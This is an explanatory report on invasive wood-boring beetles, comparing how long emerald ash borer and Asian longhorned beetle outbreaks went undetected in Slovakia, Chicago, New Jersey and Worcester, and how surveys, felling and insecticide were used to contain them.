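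The longer-term hope is parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on the borer's eggs or larvae and kill them. American entomologists began releasing Asian species in Michigan in 2007. One of them, *Tetrastichus planipennisi*, became established and within a few years was killing about a fifth of the borer larvae in the woodlots where they had released it. The wasp cannot reach larvae through the thick bark of large trees, so it helps saplings more than the mature ash that people most want to keep. Canada approved two wasp species in 2013 and at first released only *Tetrastichus*. Twelve years later the Canadian agency wrote that the country still had no way to produce wasps on a large scale.

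### Range, losses and costs

By 2025 the beetle had reached 36 American states and six Canadian provinces. Sambaraju and colleagues give five provinces, but they mention finds in Vancouver and Nova Scotia, and the agency's list of six includes both British Columbia and Nova Scotia. The Vancouver find was far west of Winnipeg, until then the site of the westernmost known infestation in Canada. The agency's paper dates the Vancouver find to 2023 in its summary and to 2024 in its fuller account.

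The emerald ash borer can kill more than 99% of the ash in a stand within six to ten years of arriving. *Identification of potential insect ecological interactions using a metabarcoding approach* (Borsato, Lunn and colleagues, 2025) puts the total loss at tens of millions of trees. It also reports that six North American ash species are now on the international Red List of threatened species, and that 43 native insects and other arthropods that feed only on ash are at risk.

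Borsato and colleagues also quote an estimate that the borer costs American local governments about $850 million a year and lowers home values by another $380 million a year. The estimate predates 2025, and many cities have by now removed most of their ash. It still shows that the burden falls mainly on local governments and homeowners. The timber trade is a small part of it, since Canada's exports of ash lumber averaged only C$32 million a year from 2020 to 2024.

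### Slovakia in 2026

A recent outbreak in Slovakia is a test of whether two decades of experience have shortened the time the beetle goes undetected. The country was unusually well prepared. Officials knew that the beetle had been in neighbouring Ukraine since 2019. From 2023 they put out about 11 baited traps a year, and in 2025 they approved a revised contingency plan and held an exercise to practise it.

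Gubka and colleagues report that on 25 June 2026 inspectors emptied a trap in a park at Streda nad Bodrogom, near the Hungarian border, and found what looked like emerald ash borers. A Slovak laboratory confirmed 18 of them eight days later. In Michigan, specialists had needed ten months after the first larva was found to identify the species. Within another week surveyors were finding infested trees, some about 7 km from the trap, and by the end of July about 20 trained inspectors had recorded 2,250 points on a shared phone map.

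Surveyors found the beetle at 149 of those points, or 6.6%. The main infested area covers more than 60,000 hectares (600 km²), about a tenth of the area mapped around Detroit by 2003. This is a first estimate, and the first estimate for Detroit more than doubled within a year. Old galleries alongside living larvae indicated that the beetle had been breeding there for several years.

Identifying the beetle and mapping the outbreak have therefore become much faster, but first detecting it has improved less. A delay of "several years" is probably shorter than the decade or so around Detroit. It is in line with the three to four years that the Canadian agency found at its new sites, and with the four to six years that, according to Sambaraju and colleagues, often pass between the first attack and visible signs.

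The Slovak traps had little chance of catching the beetle earlier. A baited trap attracts ash borers from only a few tens of metres away. If each covered a 50-metre radius, the 11 traps would have covered fewer than 9 hectares in the whole country. The beetle was probably quite common around the park by the time one trap caught 18 of them.

The ground survey had a similar weakness. Inspectors searched mostly the lowest 2 to 3 metres of each trunk because checking crowns would have taken far longer. The beetle usually starts near the top of large trees, so it is likely to be present at some of the 2,101 points where inspectors didn't find it. The contingency plan calls for an infested zone of at least 100 metres around each find, with intensive monitoring for another 10 km. That minimum is a fifth of the radius that crews cleared around Chatham.

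## The Asian longhorned beetle in Chicago, 1998 to 2008

The Asian longhorned beetle probably became established in Chicago in the early to mid-1990s, about when the emerald ash borer arrived near Detroit. It was discovered in July 1998, four years before the ash borer, and had spread to only a few neighbourhoods and suburbs, whereas the ash borer had reached several counties by the time it was found. Officials declared the longhorned beetle eradicated from Chicago in 2008.

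### A load of firewood

Around the Fourth of July weekend of 1998, Barry Albach, who worked for the park district in the suburb of Skokie, took some firewood from a colleague who lived in Ravenswood, on Chicago's North Side. The colleague had cut it from a tree overhanging his swimming pool. A few days later, with the wood still in the back of his truck, Albach saw a strange beetle on the wing mirror and several more flying around the logs. He typed "beetle" into a search engine, according to *Chicago vs. the Asian Longhorned Beetle* (Antipin and Dilley, 2004), a case study for the USDA Forest Service. The first result was a picture of the Asian longhorned beetle, with a pest alert that gave instructions to call the Department of Agriculture. The staff were a little sceptical but came to look.

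Officials had specimens by Thursday 9 July and confirmed the species on Monday 13 July. The same step took ten months in Michigan. Identification was easier in Chicago because Albach had found adults rather than larvae, and American specialists had been dealing with the species for two years.

That Monday, city, state and federal inspectors met in Ravenswood and found a tree riddled with exit holes. They started surveying within hours, and the next day divided the area into sections and worked outwards. Gina Childs, a Forest Service urban forester, remembered beetles "literally raining out of the trees" and lying squashed on the road. By the end of the year, crews had found 453 infested trees in Ravenswood. They had also found two separate colonies, one on 31 July in Addison, a suburb in DuPage County, and one on 3 August in the village of Summit. By December, they had found 46 infested trees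 in Addison and 20 in Summit.

Investigators looked for the source among local firms that imported goods from China. Customs officers visited a metal parts manufacturer in Ravenswood that bought castings from China, and found crates in its yard that had exit holes. The holes showed that beetles had once lived in the wood, though they could have left before the crates were shipped.

Specialists disagree about whether the other colonies came from Ravenswood. Haack and colleagues judged in a 2010 review that a single introduction probably caused all the Illinois infestations, while the University of Illinois wrote in 2008 that there had apparently been at least three. If there were three, the suburban colonies came from separate accidental introductions through trade and provide little evidence of how fast the beetle spread from Ravenswood.

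### How long it had been there

The beetle's arrival has no firm date. The best evidence comes from trees that crews felled in 1999. For *Anoplophora Glabripennis Within-Tree Distribution, Seasonal Development, and Host Suitability* (2006), Haack, Bauer and colleagues cut sections from 38 of them, split the wood and counted egg pits, living insects and exit holes. An exit hole means that the attack began at least a year or so earlier. All 35 trees that they compared in detail had egg pits and 33 had living insects, but only 13 had exit holes. They concluded that most of the trees were in their first to third year of attack.

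A tree in its third year of attack in the winter of 1998–99 must have received its first eggs in the summer of 1996. The beetle had therefore been in Ravenswood for at least two years when Albach found it, and probably longer, since the team sampled only the trees crews were felling on the days it was there and could easily have missed the oldest infested ones. *Have we finally squashed the beetle?* (Hawthorne 2005), in the *Chicago Tribune*, dated the start of the damage to about 1997. If trees were visibly suffering by then, the beetle must have arrived around 1993 or 1994, because crowns show no symptoms for at least three to four years, but this is weak evidence because it rests on a newspaper's approximate date.

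The size of the outbreak also suggests that the beetle was present for more than two or three years before it was discovered. Crews had found about 850 infested trees by July 1999. Growth from one infested tree to 850 in three years would mean the number multiplied by more than nine each year. Over five years, it would have multiplied by a little less than four each year, which is more plausible for an insect that mostly stays near the tree it emerged from. The outbreak could have grown faster at first if it began with several infested crates. The beetle therefore most likely arrived between 1992 and 1995, three to six years before its discovery.

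The beetle was discovered early in Chicago compared with the other outbreaks. According to GAO, it is thought to have begun infesting trees in New York in the mid-1980s, about ten years before anyone noticed it. The ash borer also went unnoticed around Detroit for about ten years. The Chicago discovery still came late, because the beetle had already passed through several generations and spread across blocks of street trees. But even at its worst, the infestation reached only a tiny part of the city. From 1998 to 2003, crews removed 958 infested street trees, fewer than one in 500 of Chicago's roughly 540,000.

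### What New York's outbreak provided

The 1996 discovery of the beetle in Brooklyn had led to the pest alert that Albach found. Christine Markham, the national director of the federal programme against the beetle, told Antipin and Dilley that federal agencies had used the two years between the Brooklyn and Chicago discoveries to learn about its biology and develop control methods. APHIS had already written an eradication plan covering surveys, quarantine, tree removal, replanting and public information, so Chicago did not need to write its own. Specialists from New York came to the first public meeting in Ravenswood and showed slides of what they had learned.

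Chicago also had advantages of its own. By 1998 the New York infestation had turned up in three of the city's boroughs and two counties on Long Island, while most of Chicago's lay within one city. The mayor, Richard M. Daley, made the beetle a priority for every city department, and local, state and federal staff worked out of one office. Stan Smith of the state agriculture department and Joe Schafer, who ran APHIS's part of the effort, had known each other for 30 years. Smith also chaired the National Plant Board, an association of state plant regulators, and recruited experienced surveyors from other states at a board meeting.

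Crews in Chicago were the first to use bucket trucks, tree climbers and imidacloprid against the beetle on a working scale, and New York later adopted all three. *The Asian Longhorned Beetle* (Haack, Poland and colleagues, 2000) reports that more than 4,800 infested trees had been cut in New York and more than 1,400 in Chicago by September 2000.

### Searching the crowns

APHIS organised its surveys by distance from the nearest infested tree:

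| Survey | Area | What crews inspected | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Within 800 m (half a mile) of an infested tree | Every host tree | Every year |
| Buffer | A further 1,600 m (one mile) beyond the core | Every host tree | Every two years |
| High-risk sites | Wherever wood from the core might have gone, such as tree firms' yards and landfills | 50 to 100 host trees a site | Every year |
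| Wider area | Out to 40 km (25 miles), beyond the regulated area | Two host trees at each of nine sites per square mile | Every three years |

Around a single isolated infested tree, the core covered about 2 km², and the core and buffer together covered about 18 km², reaching 2.4 km from the tree. Researchers who marked, released and recaptured adults found that a beetle could travel 1 to 3 km in its lifetime, so the buffer would have contained all but the longest flights.

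The wider survey was much less intensive, with inspectors checking 18 trees per square mile from the ground. Even if they spotted every infestation in the trees they checked, they would have had only about a one in six chance of finding the beetle in a square mile where 1% of host trees were infested. The survey could find a large unknown colony but would probably miss a new one.

The first inspectors worked from the ground with binoculars, which was enough while the damage was obvious. Then the Forest Service brought in a bucket truck, a lorry with a platform on a hydraulic arm. Schafer said it took only minutes in the truck to see how many infested trees the ground crews had missed. In the trees that Haack and colleagues dissected in 1999, on average about 95% of the egg pits in the sampled sections were in the crown or on the trunk just below it. Hardly any were on the lower trunk, where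 inspectors on the ground would have seen them.

Bucket trucks could reach street trees but not back gardens, and about a third of the infested trees in Chicago stood on private land or in parks. The Forest Service sent smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote forest fires and had little to do in winter, to climb these trees. By 2004 climbers had inspected more than 170,000 trees, with no accidents, according to one smokejumper. Crews using trucks and climbers doubled the count of infested trees before the next beetles emerged in late spring 1999. Some of the extra trees were infested after the first survey, when beetles were still laying eggs. But the ground crews probably missed close to half of the infested trees, and relying on them alone would have left hundreds standing.

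Surveyors also learned which trees to check first. Maples made up 43% of Chicago's street trees but 82% of the infested ones, and elms made up 4% of the street trees but 11% of the infested ones. The beetle attacked ash, birch, horse chestnut and willow less often.

### A winter's wait, then chainsaws

Officials planned to cut and chip every infested tree, but left them standing from July 1998 until the following February. They feared that felling the trees in summer would scatter the adult beetles, because nobody knew how far the beetles would fly to find new hosts. Heavy snow in January then delayed the work by another month.

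Waiting until winter to remove the trees was probably a mistake. Adults were still about in mid-December, according to the University of Illinois, so beetles emerging from those trees had several months to lay eggs in neighbouring ones. Dennis Haugen, a Forest Service entomologist, told Antipin and Dilley that later research on the beetle's flight would probably have led to a different decision. Nobody measured how many more trees were lost because of the delay. The project manager and the residents all remembered the 1998 trees standing until winter, although Hawthorne wrote that officials removed trees within days of finding a beetle. That was true of later finds, such as the three maples in Kilbourn Park, west of Ravenswood, in July 1999.

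In early February 1999, crews cut about 450 street trees within days. A quarantine had made it illegal to remove hardwood firewood from the mapped area, along with logs, branches and nursery stock of host trees. The programme gave tree firms a place to have their wood chipped and burned, which made it easier for them to comply.

Further colonies turned up in Park Ridge in September 1999 and near O'Hare airport in November 2000. Antipin and Dilley list how many infested trees surveyors and residents found in each year:

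| Year | Ravenswood, with Kilbourn Park and Oz Park | Addison | Summit | Park Ridge | O'Hare | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 453 | 46 | 20 | – | – | 519 |
| 1999 | 712 | 11 | 5 | 4 | – | 732 |
| 2000 | 183 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 210 |
| 2001 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 2002 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 2003 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 1,440 | 58 | 25 | 7 | 23 | 1,553 |

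The suburban colonies were all small, and at each one crews found the last infested tree within two years of the first. In Ravenswood, more than five years passed between the first find and the last.

### Insecticide instead of more felling

EPPO's *Situation of Anoplophora glabripennis in North America* (1998) called chemical control impractical because the beetle spends most of its life inside wood. A systemic insecticide can reach insects there because it spreads through the tree's tissues. APHIS scientists tested one, imidacloprid, in China, Illinois and New York, and crews began using it in Chicago in spring 2000.

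The tests led to a recommendation to treat or remove every apparently healthy host tree within 200 m of an infested one. Residents who had already lost most of the trees on their street strongly opposed removing healthy ones, so the programme chose treatment. At first, workers injected the trunks and had to stand by each tree until the injectors emptied. Later they injected the soil around the roots, which was faster and cheaper and let them treat far more trees.

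APHIS widened the treatment radius from 200 m to 400 m in 2002 and to 800 m in 2003, so crews were then treating 16 times as much ground around each find as in 2000. They treated about 92,000 trees in Illinois in 2003. According to Hawthorne, they planned to treat only 4,000 in 2005.

From 2000 to the end of the programme, crews made 286,227 treatments, counting a tree again each year it was treated. The policy was to treat each tree for at least three years, so the number of different trees cannot have been much above 95,000.

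It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the insecticide, because nobody left a comparable area untreated. Crews had found 94% of the infested trees by the end of 2000, and in 2000, the first year of treatment, they treated only the suburban colonies and a small part of Ravenswood. The fall from 732 infested trees in 1999 to 210 in 2000 was therefore mostly the result of finding and felling them. The insecticide probably mattered more at the end, when a few infested trees remained among tens of thousands of healthy ones and a missed tree could have restarted the outbreak.

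### Neighbours and new trees

More than 600 people attended the first public meeting in Ravenswood and questioned officials for two hours. City staff went door to door with leaflets, and the city set up a telephone line, 74-BEETLE. Daley promised that homeowners would pay nothing for removal. Residents worried about spreading the beetle themselves. Visitors were coming to look at it, and some people feared that beetles would drop into open cars or ride the elevated train to other districts.

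On the night before the felling, somebody pinned poems to the trees. The next day people stood in groups and cried as the trees came down, and schoolchildren watched from the steps of a church school. Many of the trees had replaced elms killed by Dutch elm disease about 50 years earlier. Gina Bader, who photographed the work, said her street became hotter and sunnier afterwards, and noisier because the trees had muffled the trains. Churches held services for people who were grieving.

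Not everyone missed the trees. Owners who lost private trees could choose a replacement tree, a mixture of a tree and shrubs, or nothing, and Schafer was surprised by how many chose nothing. Some residents asked crews to remove trees they simply disliked.

The city replaced every felled street tree, mostly between April and June 1999, with a mixture of species that the beetle does not attack. The federal government gave $500,000, the city matched it, and residents raised more than $200,000 for additional planting. Residents did not want spindly saplings, so the city planted larger trees, which may have been a poor choice. On a tour reported in Lawn & Landscape's *Money Sought to Fight Invasive Species Including Asian Long Horned Beetle*, the city forester Joe McCarthy pointed out some that were yellowing and losing leaves because they had trouble taking root. Bader's building lost its new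 tree, planted on a hot July weekend, and neighbours began watering the others. Six years later Cheryl Shure, who had lost a 100-year-old ash, still thought that her block had gone from having the finest tree to the saddest.

Smokejumpers who had worked in both New York and Chicago found Chicago easier. One of them, Nancy Floyd, said that getting into yards in New York was "a daily battle", while people in Chicago knew why she was there. Access mattered because climbers had to enter private gardens to inspect a large share of the host trees.

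Antipin and Dilley interviewed 23 people about why the programme worked. Public outreach came up in 65% of the interviews, political support in 60%, the small size of the infestation in 40% and early detection in 30%. These shares are a poor guide to what caused the success. Most of the interviewees had worked on the programme or lived near it, and both authors worked for the Forest Service, one of the programme's partners. They also left early detection out of the discussion because the beetle was already established when the programme began.

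### The last beetle and the declaration

In October 2003 a passer-by saw a beetle on a light pole near Oz Park, south of Ravenswood. Inspectors then found three infested trees nearby, the last in Chicago. In February 2004 the state added 6.7 square miles (17 km²) to the quarantine.

Under the federal plan of 1999, an area could leave the quarantine after two years of clean surveys, and the beetle could be declared eradicated there after four. Addison and Summit left the quarantine in February 2004 and the Ravenswood core in April 2005. Officials declared the beetle eradicated from Illinois on 17 April 2008, the year the plan had forecast. The plan had also forecast eradication in New York for 2009, but budget cuts and a larger infestation made that impossible. After the Illinois announcement, University of Illinois entomologists cautioned that "it is impossible to be sure that no more survive".

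*Asian longhorned beetle successes and challenges in 2008* (Baca, Twardowski and Markham, 2009) gives a final count of 1,551 infested trees and 220 high-risk host trees. The infested total is two fewer than the 2003 tally. The quarantine covered 35 square miles (about 90 km²) at its largest. Crews felled few healthy trees, about one for every seven infested ones, whereas crews in New Jersey later felled far more healthy trees than infested ones.

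The State of Illinois spent $6.9 million on the programme through 2008, not including federal spending. The federal government paid 82% of the cost of fighting all the American outbreaks combined. If it paid the same share in Illinois, the total was about $38 million, or nearly $25,000 for each infested tree. The true figure could be well above or below this, since federal spending also included research. The beetle could have attacked about 2.5 million trees in Chicago, which a Forest Service team had valued at $1.2 billion.

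### One beetle in Deerfield

On 1 August 2008, less than four months after the declaration, a shopper found a beetle on a tyre in a shopping mall car park in Deerfield, a suburb north of Chicago, and sent it to the village's public works department. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Asian longhorned beetle found in Deerfield*, state and federal officials confirmed that it was an Asian longhorned beetle and began checking the hardwood trees within half a mile. They did not know whether it had survived the eradication programme or come from elsewhere.

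The Deerfield beetle was more likely a new arrival than a descendant of the Chicago population. EPPO's *Situation of Anoplophora glabripennis in the USA* (2008) places Deerfield 20 km north of the old regulated area, many times farther than the beetle normally flies. A Chicago lineage would also have had to breed undetected for almost five years, despite surveys of every host tree around the earlier finds. A vehicle or shipment could have brought a single adult from elsewhere.

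Surveyors searched Deerfield extensively and found no infested trees, as the University of Illinois (2009) reported and Illinois Extension (2021) repeated. By 2021, a colony that had started in 2008 would have had time for at least six generations, enough to produce dead trees and visible holes in a suburb whose residents had been told what to look for. EPPO still lists the beetle as eradicated from Illinois.

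## The Asian longhorned beetle in New Jersey, 2002 to 2013

New Jersey had two outbreaks of the Asian longhorned beetle, and residents discovered both. In October 2002 a man reported the beetle in Jersey City, which faces Manhattan across the Hudson River. In August 2004 another man found it in Carteret, an industrial borough about 20 km to the southwest. The beetle had been breeding there for longer and had spread to the neighbouring towns of Woodbridge, Rahway and Linden. Officials eradicated it from both places, felling 461 trees in Jersey City and more than 21,500 around Carteret.

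### Nine acres in Jersey City

The man in Jersey City saw a beetle fly onto a tree, according to the University of Vermont's *Infestations*. He recognised what it might be only when he saw a news report about the pest, and he then called the state's agriculture department. Inspectors found about 100 infested trees on nine acres (3.6 hectares) of Newport, a waterfront development, and later surveys raised the count to 113, all in Jersey City.

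The New Jersey Department of Agriculture's *State and Federal Officials Declare Asian Longhorned Beetle Eradicated in Hudson County* (2008) reports that crews removed the 113 infested trees and 348 high-risk host trees. The department quarantined everything within a mile and a half (2.4 km), including part of Hoboken. Many of the trees belonged to one developer, the Lefrak Organization, which probably made access much easier than in New York, where climbers had to persuade one private owner after another to let them into their yards. A federal grant of $477,228 paid for 433 replacement trees.

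Crews never found another infested tree there. Officials declared the beetle eradicated from Jersey City and Hoboken on 7 April 2008, ten days before the declaration in Illinois.

### Carteret and its neighbours

Don Base, a mechanic, found a beetle in his Carteret yard on 2 August 2004 while using a weed trimmer. Lawn & Landscape's *Tree-killing Bug Resurfaces in a North Jersey Backyard* reports that he recognised it from television coverage in 2002, put it in a jar in his freezer and called the state. In two days, inspectors found signs of attack on only one tree, a maple two doors away. Then a second resident, who had followed the news about Base's beetle, told officials about what proved to be a much larger infestation. By early September inspectors had found more than 400 infested trees.

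Publicity about earlier outbreaks therefore helped in both places, as the pest alert from New York had helped in Chicago. Haack and colleagues note that members of the public were the first to report every infestation discovered through 2008, including the one in Worcester, Massachusetts. Jersey City and Carteret both lay within the outermost survey area around New York's infested trees, but inspectors checked very few trees there, so it is not surprising that residents found the beetles first.

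Felling began on 29 November 2004, after the adults had died. Officials expected to remove about 4,000 trees, including infested trees and the high-risk hosts around them. Removals exceeded that estimate because crews were clearing host trees within a quarter of a mile (400 m) of infested ones and surveyors kept finding infested trees in new places.

In November 2004, surveyors found an infested tree in Rahway, near the western edge of the quarantine. It had exit holes, so adult beetles had already left it. According to the New Jersey Department of Agriculture (2005), that single tree meant extending the zone by a quarter of a mile and felling about 1,400 more trees. Crews felled host trees within that distance because, according to the University of Vermont, research had shown that they were likely to turn out infested later if left standing.

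In April 2005 climbers found six infested red maples in woods in Linden, one of them with exit holes. Epstein (2005), in *Tree-killing beetles seen in six more N.J. maples*, reported that planned removals had by then risen to about 8,600 trees. Climbers had inspected more than 12,000 trees, and crews had begun using imidacloprid to treat the more than 20,000 host trees still standing in the zone.

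### The source in eastern Linden

By early 2006, surveys in Linden were finding single infested trees with no cluster nearby that could have supplied the beetles. One, a horse chestnut found in late March, had about 20 fresh egg pits but no exit holes, so the female that laid the eggs had emerged somewhere else.

State and federal staff put the isolated finds into a computer model to work out where the beetles might be coming from. The model identified a possible source in an industrial area in eastern Linden, between the New Jersey Turnpike and a tidal channel called the Arthur Kill. The area was outside the quarantine and nobody had surveyed it. Inspectors went there in April 2006 and found large trees with exit holes so old that the bark had healed over them.

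The New Jersey Department of Agriculture announced the find in *Concentration of At Least 300 Large Infested Trees May be Key* (2006), but the 300 in the title is too high. Landscape Architect and Specifier News reported about 50 mature infested trees at the site, which fits the counts for the whole outbreak. Crews had removed 528 infested trees across the outbreak by the end of March, according to the department's *New Tree Infested with Asian Longhorned Beetle Expands Eradication Effort* (2006), and the final total was 616. The figure of 300 may have included high-risk trees.

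The fifty trees had been producing many beetles for years. In March 2007 surveyors began finding infested trees on Prall's Island, a bird sanctuary in the Arthur Kill that belongs to New York City. NYC Parks' *Pralls Island* reported 37 infested maples and birches there and one infested tree on Staten Island. No one lived on Prall's Island to notice the beetles, and surveyors reached it almost a year after the find in eastern Linden.

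The last infested tree on the New Jersey side was found in April 2006, 20 months after Base's beetle. Officials declared the beetle eradicated on 14 March 2013, based on three years of clean surveys, according to EPPO's *Anoplophora glabripennis eradicated from New Jersey (US)*. The beetles just across the water may have prolonged the wait. The New Jersey Department of Agriculture's *Officials eradicate Asian longhorned beetle from state* (2013) gives a total of 21,981 trees removed in the two outbreaks. That matches the sum of the 730 infested and 21,251 high-risk trees that Haack and colleagues list for the state, although the department's own counts of infested trees, 113 and 616, add up to 729.

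### Where the beetles came from

Officials first assumed that the Carteret beetles had come from New York or Jersey City. Base's yard was close to a freight line and the Turnpike, and somebody could easily have brought in infested wood from a quarantined area. Within months, DNA tests showed that the beetles had come from neither place.

Carter, Smith and Harrison (2009), in *Genetic analyses of the Asian longhorned beetle*, compared the populations using mitochondrial DNA and microsatellites. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to offspring, so it traces female lines. Microsatellites are short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between individuals, which helps tell closely related populations apart. They concluded that the Jersey City beetles were an offshoot of the New York City population and that the Carteret beetles were a separate introduction from Asia. They could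 not identify the source in China because people there had moved so much infested wood that the populations were mixed.

The Jersey City outbreak was therefore a satellite of the New York infestation, which officials had been fighting since 1996. The DNA cannot show how the beetles crossed the Hudson. They may have flown from Manhattan or arrived in a truckload of wood.

The origin of the Linden infestation is harder to explain. Sawyer and Panagakos (2009), in *Spatial dynamics of the Asian longhorned beetle*, reconstructed the spread from field studies and population analyses. They judged that the beetles in eastern Linden were unrelated to Carteret's and dated the colony's start to 2000, but expected pending DNA results to help clarify its origin. Carter, Smith and Harrison, however, found that the Linden beetles descended from Carteret's.

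Another result from the same laboratory may help to reconcile the map with the DNA evidence. In *Analysis of genetic diversity in an invasive population of Asian long-horned beetles*, Carter, Smith and colleagues compared beetles at 16 microsatellite sites. All 23 beetles from Jersey City had different genotypes, as did all 22 from Carteret, but 72 beetles from Linden had only 14 genotypes between them. This would be expected if very few beetles had founded the Linden colony. If those founders came from Carteret, in a load of wood or on an unusually long flight, the colony would look like a separate introduction on the map, but its DNA would still show that it was related to the Carteret beetles. This is a guess, but it fits both the map and the DNA, and the DNA is the better guide to ancestry.

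### How long they had been there

Sawyer and Panagakos concluded that the beetle had been in Carteret since 1997, seven years before it was detected. In March 2005 the state had estimated that the outbreak was about six years old, but crews were still finding infested trees then, so the later analysis deserves more weight.

Researchers can date an infestation from the beetles' exit holes. A tree grows new wood over a wound each year, so cutting through a healed hole can show when the beetle left. Canadian officials discovered the beetle in Toronto in September 2003, in an industrial area on the city's northern edge. Using a method from Alan Sawyer, an entomologist at APHIS, Carter and colleagues estimated from the holes there that it had arrived in 1996 or 1997.

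The size of the Jersey City outbreak gives a rough idea of its age. Around Carteret, the number of infested trees grew from perhaps one to 616 in seven years, multiplying by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the Jersey City outbreak would have taken about five years to reach 113 infested trees. At the faster rate estimated for Chicago, a little under four times a year, it would have taken three and a half. These estimates put the beetle's arrival between 1997 and 1999, when it was certainly in New York. If several beetles crossed the river at the same time, the outbreak could be younger.

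The beetle went unreported in Carteret for a long time, although its damage was easy to see. Sawyer and Panagakos report trees with hundreds of exit holes, visible from the ground, in a busy district of shops and houses. Some residents must have noticed the holes but thought nothing of them or told nobody. Even after news coverage of the Jersey City infestation in 2002, nobody reported the holes for nearly two years.

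Sawyer (2007), in *Infestation dynamics of the Asian longhorned beetle in the United States*, compared the introductions in New York, Chicago, Toronto and Carteret and found the same pattern in each. Each began near an importer of Asian goods. The beetles then multiplied unnoticed for several years, mostly close to where they had started, and satellite populations appeared a few hundred metres to 40 km away.

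People probably caused the longest of those jumps. Carter, Smith and Harrison suspect that cut wood from New York City started the infestations on Long Island, and 40 km is far beyond the beetle's ordinary range. Sawyer also found the infestations to be patchy at every scale, with clumps and gaps on a street as well as across a county. This makes delimitation difficult, because an empty stretch might be the edge of the infestation or only a gap like the one between Carteret and eastern Linden.

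### Trees felled for each infested tree

Subtracting Jersey City from the state's figures leaves 616 or 617 infested trees and 20,903 high-risk host trees for the Carteret outbreak. The ratio of healthy-looking trees to infested ones differed enormously among outbreaks:

| Outbreak | Detection delay | Infested trees cut | High-risk host trees cut | High-risk trees per infested tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
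| Chicago | 3–6 years | 1,551 | 220 | 0.14 |
| Jersey City | 3–5 years (rough) | 113 | 348 | 3.1 |
| Carteret area | 7 years | 616 | 20,903 | 34 |
| Toronto | 6–7 years | 662 | about 25,000 | 38 |

(Toronto's infested trees include some that crews only suspected.)

Most of the difference between Chicago and Carteret came from policy. Chicago's programme relied on insecticide for healthy trees. Around Carteret, crews felled the host trees near infested ones and used insecticide on many of those farther out. In Toronto, Canadian officials felled every tree of the most susceptible kinds within 400 m and used no insecticide. Toronto and Carteret had outbreaks of similar age and size, used a similar felling radius, and had almost the same ratio.

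Under the same rule, Chicago would have lost far more trees than it did. In 2003 its crews treated about 92,000 trees within 800 m of finds. A 400 m radius covers a quarter of that area, so felling instead of treating might have meant cutting about 23,000 trees. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the circles around neighbouring trees overlap, but it is close to the number New Jersey cut.

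The setting probably made felling easier to accept in New Jersey than in Chicago, where many of the trees shaded houses. Around Carteret the beetle had spread across what Sawyer and Panagakos describe as open marsh, fields and industrial wasteland, and into the Linden woods. By April 2008 the programme had planted 4,977 replacements, fewer than one for every four trees it had cut. It replanted mainly in residential areas and parks, so many of the felled trees had presumably stood elsewhere.

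It is unclear whether the extra felling was worth it. Crews found the last infested tree in New Jersey within 20 months of the first, while in Ravenswood that took more than five years. But New Jersey had tree climbers and insecticide from the start, and fewer than half as many infested trees. It also used more insecticide. Haack and colleagues count 480,574 treatments in New Jersey through 2008, about two-thirds more than in Illinois. The State of New Jersey spent $6.4 million over that period, slightly less than Illinois, and both programs also had federal money.

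### How much the delay explains

Crews cut 47 times as many trees around Carteret as in Jersey City. The Carteret area had 5.5 times as many infested trees, and crews there cut 8.6 times as many trees, healthy ones included, for each infested tree.

The delay in detection can explain nearly all the difference in the number of infested trees. At the Carteret growth rate, an outbreak of 113 infested trees would reach about 700 in two more years.

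Age explains less of the difference in felling per infested tree, though it does explain some. Sawyer and Panagakos argue that where host trees are plentiful, the beetles stay within a few hundred metres for years, then disperse rather suddenly as food runs short or the adults crowd one another. The beetles in Jersey City still occupied nine acres when somebody reported them. Those in Carteret had already reached several towns, and crews had to clear a circle around each isolated colony.

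But the land around the two outbreaks also differed. If crews used the same quarter-mile radius in Jersey City, they cleared about 0.8 km² containing 348 high-risk trees. The Rahway find alone added about 1,400 in roughly 0.5 km². Host trees would then have been more than six times as dense around Rahway, and part of the Jersey City circle was river. Finding the Carteret outbreak at the same age as Jersey City's would therefore have saved many trees, but crews would probably still have had to fell thousands. To prevent the colony in eastern Linden, somebody would have had to report the beetle by 2000, three years after it arrived.

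Eradication was still possible in New Jersey despite the delay in discovery, which was probably longer than Chicago's and not much shorter than Detroit's. According to Sawyer and Panagakos's reconstruction, the Carteret beetles spread only about 2.25 km by their own movement in seven years. The edge of the dying ash around Detroit moved farther than that every year, even in the slow phase before 2001.

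## Longhorned beetle outbreaks found late: Worcester, Ohio, South Carolina and Kent

Officials eradicated the Asian longhorned beetle from Chicago and New Jersey, where people found it three to seven years after it arrived. In four other places, people took longer to find it. The beetle had been breeding for about ten years in Worcester, Massachusetts, in Clermont County, Ohio, and in Kent, England, before anyone found an infested tree, and for at least seven years in Charleston County, South Carolina. The outbreaks in Worcester, Ohio and South Carolina all grew much larger than Chicago's, and all three areas were still under quarantine in 2026. The Kent outbreak was about as old as Worcester's, but crews found only 66 infested trees there and eradicated the beetle.

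### Worcester and the beetle in the collection

A woman on Whitmarsh Avenue in Worcester reported the beetle in early August 2008. On 6 August officials announced the outbreak and banned moving wood out of a 1.5-mile (2.4 km) radius. The US Department of Agriculture thought at first that the beetle had arrived in 2001 or 2002.

Then a local pest control company, Ford's Hometown Services, produced a large black beetle with white markings that it had kept since 1997. Hammel reported in *'97 beetle find is confirmed* that the department had identified it as an Asian longhorned beetle. Jeff Ford, a co-owner, had not realised what species it was. He did not know who had brought it in, but said that almost all the specimens from customers came from within two miles of the company, or five at most. Christine Markham, who ran the federal programme, cautioned that the beetle's origin was uncertain.

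Researchers also sampled trees near the probable starting point and measured how much wood the trees had grown since the beetles damaged them. *Invasion dynamics and host tree preference of the Asian Longhorned beetle* dates the start to 1998 or 1999 and suggests that adults emerged from crates or pallets left outdoors at an industrial site. The 1997 specimen is slightly earlier, but it may have come out of a crate and left no offspring, or the researchers may have missed the oldest damaged trees. Tree growth is better evidence of when the beetle began to breed, because the specimen shows only that one adult reached the company. The outbreak therefore went undetected for at least nine years, roughly as long as the ash borer's around Detroit.

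Inspectors had found about 700 infested trees when Hammel wrote. By 29 December 2011 they had found 22,766, almost 15 times Chicago's total. These trees were in an area about 20 km from north to south and 14 km from east to west. By then crews had felled 31,970 trees. If these included all the infested ones, crews had removed about 0.4 healthy-looking trees for each infested tree, compared with 34 around Carteret.

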